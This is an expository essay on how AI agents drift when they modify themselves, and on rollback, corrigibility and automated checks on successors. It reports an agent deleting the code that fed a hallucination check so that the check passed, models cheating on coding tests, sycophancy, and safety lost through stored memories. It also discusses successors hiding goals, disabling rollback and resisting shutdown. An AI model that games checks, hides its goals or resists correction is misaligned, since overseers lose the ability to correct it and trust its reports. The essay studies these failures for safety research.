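Researchers have recently begun to measure how small changes add up in *self-evolving agents*, language-model systems that improve from task to task by retraining themselves, storing lessons in a memory, writing new tools or rearranging how they work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested all four routes in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of programming problems, saving summaries of the strategies that had worked. The share of requests for harmful code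 that it refused fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent, although its weights had not changed.

Another system improved its workflow over twenty rounds, judged only by how well it solved coding problems. It ended up with a harmless-looking procedure that produces three answers independently and then selects one. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was to write malware.

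Shao and colleagues trained models for 200 steps on coding tasks that the models had set themselves, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. In a simulated customer-service job, however, an agent that learned from memory seemed stable for more than fifty rounds and then failed abruptly at about round 60. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The evidence for this sudden failure comes from ten test questions put to a single model. Several of the other experiments used a small number of handmade test cases and a language model as judge.

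Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked more closely at memory. They let each of seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, without changing its weights. All seven became more likely to carry out harmful instructions on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, which tests web-browsing agents, the rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

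A longer prompt might have caused this by itself, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate then stayed at 38 per cent, which suggests that the content of the memories was responsible. They record how to get things done, and an agent that has only done harmless tasks has no memories of refusing a task. When the researchers added experiences of refusal, the agents became safer but also began to turn down harmless requests.

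In most of these runs, safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off without recovering, though runs of more than 800 steps showed some further decline. The simplest model of accumulated drift, in which each generation loses the same share as the last, doesn't fit most of these curves. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, uses that model to calculate that a loss of 1 per cent per generation comes to about 40 per cent after fifty generations (0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.605). The survey also notes that decline can seem manageable until it suddenly reaches a tipping point.

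The experiments are some evidence against premise 2, because they show that an agent can drift a long way without anyone intending it. But the loops accepted changes to improve performance, and nothing checked safety between rounds. A routine test would have caught the fall from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. It is also unclear whether any agent's goals changed. The customer-service agent may have had the goal of getting good ratings all along and learned a bad way to get them.

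In *DoppelVet*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a loop that did have a gate. Their agents went through ten generations of updates in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments laid out like a board game. The standard gate checked the task score and the number of moves. In one environment, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. An update that leaves the sushi alone and one that knocks it aside can produce the same score in the same number of moves, so the gate cannot tell them apart. Under this gate, 30.39 per cent of runs degraded at some point.

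The researchers then had the gate find an alternative update with identical scores but visibly different behaviour, and used a language model to judge which of the two was less safe. The figure fell to 0.43 per cent. These are toy worlds where the researchers had defined harm beforehand, so the improvement may not carry over to agents that can go wrong in more ways. Still, much of the drift came from a gate that checked too little. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a chain of accepted updates can keep raising a time-limited test score while true performance falls.

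### Drift and growth

Some changes of values are improvements by the agent's own standards. A commenter on the Schelling shifts essay argued that an agent's values may change because the agent is making them consistent with one another. Philosophers call the end of this process *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person has adjusted their principles and their judgements about particular cases to fit each other. If the original values conflicted, some had to change, and it may be fair to call those mistakes. The commenter also suspected that an AI designed to make all such change impossible would no longer be fully general.

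The cause of a change is a better guide to which kind of change it is than the changed agent's approval. Gandhi at 50 is presumably content with his level and would accept 45, so his approval doesn't settle the question. Suppose Gandhi, instead of taking pills, studies a massacre that a few armed guards could have prevented, and his reluctance to use force drops from 100 to 90. He is now as willing to kill as if he had taken ten pills. But he changed because of something the original Gandhi would have recognised as a reason, and someone could have put the case to him beforehand. The pills would lower his reluctance just as much if violence were never justified.

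This suggests a test in which we describe the successor to the original, explain how it came to be that way, and ask whether the original approves. The test works quite well when the two differ only a little. When they differ more, the original may not understand the reasons for the changes, just as a ten-year-old can't really assess what she will care about at forty. A much more intelligent successor could also probably make a persuasive case for almost any change, including a bad one.

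### Comparing each version with the original

The main remedy for accumulated drift is to measure every new version against the original rather than its predecessor. Gandhi's limit then stays at 95 whichever version of him is choosing. In Tětek and colleagues' model, this would mean keeping every version within ε of the best possible score on the first utility function, which caps the loss at ε however many versions follow.

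Comparing a mind with the original also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose each pill lowers Gandhi's reluctance by one point, and the test can't detect differences of less than three points. If the testers compare him with the man he was one pill ago, he passes every time, even as his reluctance falls to zero. They notice the change at the third pill if they compare him with the original, because the total change grows with each pill while the test's precision stays the same.

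The agent must not be able to change the reference, since a later version may want to. This is why Gandhi's friend is a better safeguard than his oath. An AI's developers could keep the original's test results, or the saved copy they already need for rollback, somewhere no successor can alter them.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried a version of this with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering. The model went through up to twenty rounds of improvement on each task, and an index measured how far it had moved from its starting point. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three subjects, below a limit of 0.44. It tended to rise over the rounds on 68 tasks and was flat or fell on the other 121.

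The index measures only changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistics of the model's text, so it could miss a new goal if the agent went on writing as before. The system also stopped a run when the index passed its limit, which helps to keep the averages low. The paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that settled down within the twenty rounds, 27.5 per cent and 91.5 per cent, so its other numbers may be unreliable too.

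Even with a good measure, a strict limit would stop welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports this effect in agents that learn from experience. Safeguards cut the share of harmful updates accepted from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the share of improvements missed from zero to 16.5 per cent. They made the system more reluctant to change, but no better at judging changes. The check agreed with the agents' later performance on new tasks only about 56 per cent of the time.

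Those missed improvements were gains in skill, but comparing every change with a fixed original would also block improvements in values. The limit at 95 stops a Gandhi whose values change because he has studied the massacre, just as it stops one who takes pills. An emulation of a slave owner from 1750, held within five points of his original values, would never become an abolitionist. Everitt and colleagues describe a related problem for AI systems whose designers want them to start with a provisional utility function and learn a better one. An agent that judges everything by the provisional function has reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

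A compromise is to let people outside the agent move the reference occasionally, after reviewing what has changed and why. The slave owner could then become an abolitionist in stages. But each move of the reference is one of Gandhi's rounds. If the reviewers move it every thousand steps and allow five points each time, the fall from 100 to 50 takes ten thousand steps. They have much longer to notice the fall, but it stops only if they refuse to move the reference again.

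## What makes a change to a mind reversible

A limit on drift can stop a mind from changing further, but it doesn't repair a step that has already gone wrong. For that, the argument for small steps relies on rollback. A change to a mind is fully reversible only if it meets three conditions:

- *State*: someone can restore the mind as it was before the change.
- *Effects*: people can undo whatever the successor did in the meantime, or can live with it.
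- *Willingness*: someone who is able to restore the old mind still wants to.

A backup secures only the state.

### What a backup restores

AI researchers ordinarily save copies of a system as they develop it and record the steps in between, as Drexler (2015) notes in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. They can then return to an earlier stage, examine it and take a different path. An upload could do the same with itself, but a person with a biological brain can't, because nobody knows how to save a brain's state.

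Software agents often have several parts that change separately, so restoring one of them may not be enough. The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied became more harmful because of the memories they stored. Their weights stayed the same, so restoring the old weights would have achieved nothing. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues warn that an old part may not work with newer ones. For example, a saved grasping skill can fail if the robot's memory format has since changed. They recommend restoring the whole set of versions that worked together.

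Even then, rollback restores only the state of the computer. If a robot crushes an object while practising, restoring earlier software won't mend the object or the robot's damaged gripper. For this reason, Luo and colleagues want limits on trials and a way to stop the robot to be in place before anyone accepts a change. An AI that works only with text can also do things that a backup can't reverse, such as emailing a secret to a stranger or talking someone into quitting a job.

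### Who would go back

The commenter who proposed small steps assumed that an AI could revert any change that damaged its values. Salib replied that it makes no difference whether the AI builds a separate successor or edits itself, because in both cases the resulting agent may have different goals. If it does, it will want to keep them, for the same reason that the original wanted to keep its own. The original made the backup to protect against a change of goals, but the successor would have no reason to restore it, since doing so would put an agent with what the successor considers the wrong goals back in charge.

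Salib allows that an AI might predict a shift in its values just before it happened and stop improving itself. But he doubts it could do so unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a neural network is doing from its internals, and was closely monitoring the relevant parameters.

The objection applies to changes of goals, not to lost abilities. An upload who loses the ability to do arithmetic but keeps her goals has good reason to reverse the change, provided she notices the loss. If her goals have changed, whether she is restored depends on who has the power to restore her.

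Suppose the modified agent holds the power to undo the change. It has the best access to its own mind, and it is as capable as the mind it is judging. It could detect a change in its goals by comparing its present choices with a record of earlier ones, but detecting the change doesn't give it a motive to undo it. Gandhi at 50 can read his old diaries, agree that he has changed, and prefer the man he is now. A timer that restores the old version after a week would help only if the modified agent couldn't cancel it.

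An unmodified copy of a mind still has the original goals, so it would want to undo a harmful change to them. It first has to detect the change in its successor, which is fairly easy if the successor is only slightly more capable. But if the same copy checks every successor, the gap in capability grows. If each version is 2 per cent more capable than the last, after a hundred steps the newest is about seven times as capable as the copy. A more recent version would be closer in capability, but its goals may already have drifted.

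The copy might also be too willing or too reluctant to revert the change. If its goal is to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, it has a reason to replace even a perfectly faithful successor. If the agents are uploaded people, restoring the old version might mean ending the life of someone with months of memories of her own, so a decent copy would hesitate to do it.

The last possibility is that an outside party, such as an AI's developers or the friend who guards Gandhi's possessions, reverses the change. A change in the agent's goals doesn't directly change theirs, but they have only indirect evidence of it. A much more capable successor may be able to hide that evidence, persuade them that the change is an improvement, or disable the means of restoring the old version. Luo and colleagues recommend that a separately controlled service keep the emergency stops and the authority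 to approve changes. This works as long as the successor can't get around the service.

### Faults that take time to show

An upload could test a modification on a copy of itself before adopting it. Yudkowsky warns that this might not reveal every problem, because some forms of madness could incubate for a while before anyone saw them. Even a guard who wants to restore the old mind must therefore do it in time:

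time to detect + time to restore < time to lasting harm

The time to detect a fault includes the period when it has no visible effect and the time people then need to notice and confirm it. Suppose a fault stays hidden for seven days, people take three more to notice and confirm it, and restoring the old version takes one. If the successor would need thirty days to do lasting harm, people have nineteen days to spare.

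Now suppose the successor does everything ten times faster. The harm comes after three days instead of thirty. The fault also shows sooner if the successor's own activity exposes it, but the people are no faster than before.

| | Original speed | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Fault stays hidden | 7 days | 0.7 days |
| People confirm it | 3 days | 3 days |
| People restore the old version | 1 day | 1 day |
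| Total | 11 days | 4.7 days |
| Lasting harm | 30 days | 3 days |

The old version now comes back almost two days too late. With these figures, people have 23 days between the first sign of trouble and lasting harm, or 23/*s* days if the successor works *s* times as fast as the original. They need four days, so they can cope with a successor up to 5.75 times as fast. If the fault shows only on a particular date, no matter how fast the successor works, that limit is lower.

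Developers cannot respond in time to prevent lasting harm if that harm is the first sign of a fault. An agent with the wrong goals might deliberately hide them by behaving as its developers wish until they can no longer correct it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. To detect the fault earlier, the developers would need evidence from the agent's internals, or from tests that it mistook for real opportunities to act on its goals.

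People can gain time by running a successor slowly, or by keeping it away from dangerous tools for a trial period. They may also need to wait between steps. If an agent makes one modification a day and a fault stays hidden for a week, seven more modifications will follow before anyone sees a problem. With a saved copy from each day, testers could look for the faulty modification by testing the middle copy and repeatedly halving the range, which takes three tests for eight modifications. But each test might last a week, and testers would have to assume that a single modification caused the fault.

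### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The cause may have been a combination of changes rather than any one of them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

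OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI therefore detected the problem about three days after the release began and finished restoring the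 old version about two days later.

OpenAI could restore the previous version of the model because it had kept a copy, but this didn't undo what users had done in the meantime. If someone had quit a job because the model encouraged it, restoring the old version would not have given them the job back.

OpenAI chose to reverse the change. GPT-4o had no control over which version the company ran and, as far as anyone knows, did nothing to prevent its replacement. But the people judging it nearly failed because the fault was pleasant. A change that makes a mind more agreeable can win over the people who are supposed to reverse it. OpenAI has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good. The case shows that a company can reverse a change to a passive system within days, but it provides little evidence about a system that would resist.

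### An agent that lets others change it back

A corrigible agent would not resist correction, even if its goals had changed. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set four requirements for such an agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents. If every successor were corrigible, Salib's objection would lose most of its force.

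Soares and colleagues argue that penalising an agent for deception is not enough, because the agent would still have a motive to mislead its programmers and would look for ways the penalty didn't cover. They would rather build an agent that never has the motive.

"Corrigibility" studies a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent starts with a normal utility function, which may contain mistakes. If someone presses the button, a shutdown utility function applies instead and rewards the agent for shutting down. The two are hard to balance. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on as normal, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and disabling the button would lose the agent 1 point.

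If shutting down is worth 2 points, leaving the button alone gives the agent 6 on average and disabling it gives 9, so it disables the button. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone gives 15, but making sure someone presses it gives 20. The agent might then do something harmful to make its programmers press the button. If shutting down is worth exactly 10, the agent has no reason to interfere.

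This balance would not last, because the agent's prospects keep changing. A method called *utility indifference* therefore adjusts the reward for shutdown continually:

value if pressed = shutdown utility + (expected normal utility if not pressed − expected shutdown utility if pressed)

Whatever the agent does, it now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. It won't give up anything to prevent the press, and it shuts down once someone presses the button.

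But the agent also won't give up any normal utility to keep shutdown working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machines respond to the shutdown command would take a moment and lower its normal utility by 0.001 points. Skipping this step would lower its expected shutdown utility by a million points, because the machines would keep running. But the correction in brackets would rise by the same million, so only the 0.001 points affect the agent's choice, and it skips the step. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in normal utility and however large the loss in shutdown utility.

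This flaw is serious for an agent that modifies itself in small steps. It might accept shutdown but write a successor that doesn't, because the successor's code is slightly shorter. The method also gives the agent an incentive to have its shutdown button pressed when an outcome is bad. If the agent will get 10 points when a coin lands heads and none when it lands tails, it does best to build a device that presses the button on tails, because it judges its prospects only by the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the device in place those are all heads.

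Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements. They also couldn't say how much effort an agent should put into keeping itself correctable, since one that put in unlimited effort might go on checking its shutdown mechanism forever. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the results follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything peculiar to shutdown. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility might therefore avoid them. Luo and colleagues mention a partial example. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to avoid interruptions, but some learning methods, including the widely used Q-learning, don't teach it either to avoid or to seek them.

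Another idea is to make the agent uncertain about what people value, so that it treats a shutdown command as evidence that it is doing something wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this incentive to obey can disappear if the programmers misspecify the rewards the agent considers possible. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be quite unsure which drugs work best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

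### Whether a roughly corrigible agent would improve

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. In an essay with the same title, *Corrigibility* (2017), he considers an agent that tries to do what its overseer wants at the time. It lets itself be turned off because the overseer wants that, and it has no separate utility function for shutdown to balance against a normal one. He thinks such an agent doesn't need detailed knowledge of human values, since it is easy to predict that people don't want an AI to lie to them or ignore an off button.

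An ordinary agent with slightly wrong goals builds successors that share those goals, so the error persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it understands those preferences imperfectly, it knows the overseer would want it to understand them better. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that an agent anywhere near it tends to move closer.

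If he is right, capability could accumulate over many steps without drift accumulating too. Suppose each step adds 1 point of error. Without correction, the error reaches 100 points after 100 steps. If the agent and its overseer repair a tenth of the accumulated error at every step, it levels off at about 10 points, because by then they remove as much as each step adds.

Christiano cautions that an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values could become an adversary if its values differed slightly from the overseer's. He also grants that some small changes would take an agent out of the basin, and that an AI that learns corrigibility in training might fail in situations unlike its training. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that seems corrigible below human level might reconsider corrigibility once it is smarter and behave in unforeseen ways. Christiano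 instead expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, so the agent wouldn't treat it as a rule to reconsider.

Jeremy Gillen challenges the idea on different grounds in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), arguing that an agent and its developers can repair only the flaws they find. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test on a lake but must deliver a cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake reveal leaks and drag, which are easy to fix. After that, the builders can learn nothing more from the tests and need a theory of how storms differ from lakes. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes when it has worked on many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

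In the numerical example, suppose that a tenth of the error each step adds is hidden from both the agent and the overseer. The visible part levels off at 9 points, but the hidden part reaches 10 after a hundred steps and 100 after a thousand. Gillen adds that training can make the problem worse. Developers who see bad behaviour usually train the AI on examples that discourage it. The behaviour disappears, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only the evidence of it.

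One answer is to take the AI through these new conditions slowly and look for problems at every stage. Gillen doesn't think this helps much, because by the time an AI discovers it would rather not be corrigible, it may be intelligent enough to hide that, especially if it can recognise a test.

I think this is a strong reason to doubt that an agent's own efforts would remove every flaw, but a weaker reason to accept Gillen's further conclusion that the approach is almost certain to fail. That conclusion depends on how many serious flaws would escape every test. He estimates this by imagining how various AI designs could go wrong, and he acknowledges that looking for failures this way could exaggerate the risk.

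### Testing, rewinding and training again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes how developers might proceed without settling that dispute. They train a model to be helpful and honest, and repeatedly check it for misalignment with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for its approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again with a different procedure. They release the model once the warning signs have stopped, and keep monitoring it. If they keep failing in the same way, they change the plan.

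Developers can also undo a change even if the later model is unwilling, by restoring a copy from before the bad goals appeared, as long as they still control the computers. Drexler similarly suggests restarting from an early, unproblematic copy, so that developers aren't working against an adversary.

Anthropic is betting that this loop will end after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model which passes is very likely to be aligned. The plan assumes that if a model is misaligned enough to do irreparable harm, some known technique could reveal it in time. It also assumes that existing training methods can produce an aligned model, though not reliably, and that a theory good enough to predict the result won't arrive soon. As early evidence, Anthropic cites its own model Claude 3.7. Partly trained versions cheated on coding tasks in tests, and changes to the training reduced the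 cheating but didn't eliminate it.

Repeated testing favours models that can pass, whether or not they are aligned. Suppose the tests catch 99 per cent of misaligned models and pass every aligned one, and developers retrain until a model passes. The result depends heavily on how often training goes wrong:

| Share of attempts that are misaligned | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
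|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% |

A long run of failures is therefore a reason to be wary of the model that finally passes, even if the tests are as good as ever. The tests may also become less reliable if the changes made after each failure teach the models to avoid detection. Anthropic thinks developers with many excellent and varied tests might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times, while those with only two or three could run into trouble after a few rounds.

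The plan is meant for AI systems at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expects its main assumptions to begin failing once systems reason much better than people, because those systems might get past the tests in ways no human had thought of. It hopes that by then the earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research, including checking their successors.

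## Whether a mind can vouch for a smarter version of itself

If AI systems are to check their successors, they will have to judge minds more capable than their own. The strictest test they could use is to require a mathematical proof that each change is an improvement before making it.

### A machine that waits for proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such an agent in 2003 and called it the *Gödel machine*, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It has a program for its ordinary tasks, a utility function, and axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. While it works, it also searches for a proof that switching now to a particular new program would yield more expected utility than carrying on as before, and it rewrites itself only when it finds one. Carrying on includes searching for something better, so the machine won't switch for a small gain if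 waiting has higher expected utility. The new program can replace any part of the machine, even the part that searches for proofs.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that uncertainty about the world is no obstacle in principle, because the axioms can include probabilities. But it is hard to prove anything useful about a complex learning system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool sounds helpful, but it may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different set-up. In practice, developers find out whether it helps by trying it.

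A gate that accepts a change only when a fixed formal system proves it is an improvement will accept only real improvements, provided the system's axioms are true. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list everything the system proves by generating proofs one after another, but it can't list every real improvement. This is because a new program may be better only because the old one would run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can identify every program that never finishes.

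### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

An agent can prove that a new sorting routine always gives the same results as its old one in less time, without assessing its own reasoning. It is harder to vouch for a successor whose decisions the agent can't work out in advance. If the agent could predict them all, it would have little use for a smarter successor, so it has to show that the decisions will be good without knowing what they will be. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call this *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what a greater intelligence would do.

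Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, explain why an agent that relies on proof gets stuck here. Suppose the agent and its successor both reason in the same formal system, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must prove the following for every action *b*:

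if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe

This amounts only to trusting T. But according to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P. The agent can therefore establish the statement about *b* only if T already proves that *b* is safe, so it still has to check the successor's actions one by one, which it wanted to avoid.

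The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P".

1. Formal systems like T can express sentences that refer to themselves. One such sentence, S, amounts to "if T proves S, then P".
2. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can reproduce. Combining this with S itself, T proves P.
3. By the assumption, if T proves P, then P. So if T proves S, then P.
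4. The last sentence is S itself, and T can carry out all the reasoning that led to it. So T proves S.
5. By step 2, T proves P.

If P is the statement that 0 = 1, the theorem implies Gödel's earlier result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. An agent that could certify all its own reasoning in this way could also prove that 0 = 1 and, by the same argument, that any action is safe.

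The obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent, with the same goals and axioms, so it doesn't show that the successor is dangerous. The agent can't prove that its own reasoning is sound, even if it is.

### Weaker successors and other escapes

An agent can vouch for a successor that reasons in a weaker formal system than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred modifications, the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve any successor. It may have become much faster and better informed, but each modification has left it less able to vouch for the next.

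This limit is awkward for a strategy that needs many small steps. A designer could start the chain at a trillion, since a higher system takes hardly any more space to write down, and the limit might then never matter in practice. But each new agent would still have to rely on weaker axioms than its predecessor, even if the predecessor's axioms were sound.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe Fallenstein's method of replacing the falling number with an unspecified one, κ. Every agent uses the same system and trusts its successor's proofs with κ − 1 in place of κ. The chain has no stated end, but the agent gets a guarantee for an unspecified number of further steps, not all of them.

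Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* shows what can go wrong if we simply give the agent complete trust in its successors as an extra axiom. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed eventually, but will press it itself only if it can't prove that a successor will. It reasons that its successor will either press the button or hold back after proving that a later successor will press it. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it holds back. Every successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

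*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved and revises them as it computes. The paper judges these probabilities by treating them as prices at which imagined traders can bet. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 0.7, traders can pay 0.7 for a bet that returns 1 if the statement is true. The probabilities count as good if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

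An algorithm that meets this standard comes to trust its own later conclusions:

P_now( φ, given that P_later(φ) is at least *p* ) ≳ *p*

If the algorithm learns that it will later assign a statement φ a probability of at least 90 per cent, it assigns φ a probability of about 90 per cent or more now. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the algorithm isn't proving that its later conclusions are true.

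The result is approximate. The error shrinks as the algorithm runs, but there is no useful limit on how long this takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. A more important limitation for self-modification is that the theorem covers only trust in a later stage of the *same* algorithm, which has had more time to think. It doesn't cover a successor with a different design or whether a successor will keep the same goals, so it is more useful to a mind deciding whether to think for longer than to one deciding whether to let someone rebuild it.

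### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Developers of today's AI systems mostly rely on tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* asks what any automatic gate could achieve, whether it is a set of tests, a program that reviews code or another AI system. The gate examines the current agent and a proposed successor, and always answers yes or no.

No gate that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. This is true even under a very simple standard of quality, where a program is good if it prints 1 and bad otherwise. If the current agent prints 0, a proposed successor could run a copy of the gate on its own code, then print 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. A standard theorem of computer science guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The gate must then either accept a bad program or reject a real improvement.

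The gate is still impossible if it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, because a self-referential candidate can defeat that search too. Letting it use random coin tosses and make occasional mistakes doesn't help either. If it erred at most a third of the time on each candidate, a second program could work through all the possible tosses, take the majority verdict and never err, which the theorem rules out.

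Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to build the troublesome candidate on purpose. But the candidate still exists, and an AI that proposes many changes may learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. The theorem covers only fully automatic gates, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

The candidate is contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary proposals resemble it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious gate. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, and a more useful one could reject whatever it can't analyze, including any candidate that seems to contain a copy of the gate. It would miss some improvements, and progress might be slow or stop. But for an agent that mainly wants to avoid disaster, missing a good upgrade is less harmful than accepting a bad one.

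### A test score that rises while performance falls

A gate can avoid this trap if it limits each test and considers only a finite number of proposals. Suppose it runs every candidate for at most T steps of computation, then accepts one that scores higher than the current agent. The contrived candidate now scores nothing, because it would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps. The gate finds an improvement whenever the list contains one and never accepts a candidate that isn't one, but "improvement" here means only a higher score within the time limit.

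*The Self-Improvement Problem* then constructs a chain in which every update raises this score and lowers true performance. For example, the first agent solves all ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test. Each update makes the agent fast at one more task and makes it fail another completely.

| Update | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
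| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update passes the gate, yet the agent ends up able to do only half of what it could at the start, even though nobody has tried to deceive the gate. Comparing each version with the original, the main remedy for accumulated drift, wouldn't help either, because the original scores zero on this test. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. It is an open question how quickly losses could build up if whoever proposes the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

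### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Zhang and colleagues built a working system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, that judges changes to itself entirely by testing. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. Only this code changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

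After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains also held when the researchers switched to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one 59.5 per cent.

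The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that did worse than their own parents. A gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected both, ending the line that led to that agent. The archive let the system keep a poor version, build on it and return to another line if it led nowhere. This is reasonable in a sealed environment with time limits, where a bad version can do little harm. An agent that had to replace itself with each new version, and act in the world in the meantime, couldn't safely accept worse versions in this way. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that rates versions by the productivity of their whole line of descendants.

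Zhang and colleagues also used their system to tackle a fault in Claude, which sometimes reported results from tools it hadn't run. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's ordinary text meant that it was imitating a tool instead of using one. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, it had deleted the code that inserted them, so the check had nothing left to detect.

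The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they saw more of this behaviour when they didn't hide it. They caught the trick because they could read the changes, which is easy in a few hundred lines of code. A change to a model's weights would be much harder to read.

### Acceptance by statistics

Tests are also noisy. If a gate allows a 5 per cent risk of error each time, and an agent proposes a hundred changes that make no difference, the gate will almost certainly accept at least one. Wu and colleagues instead divide a single 5 per cent risk over the whole chain:

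risk allowed at attempt *k* = 5% / (*k* × (*k* + 1))

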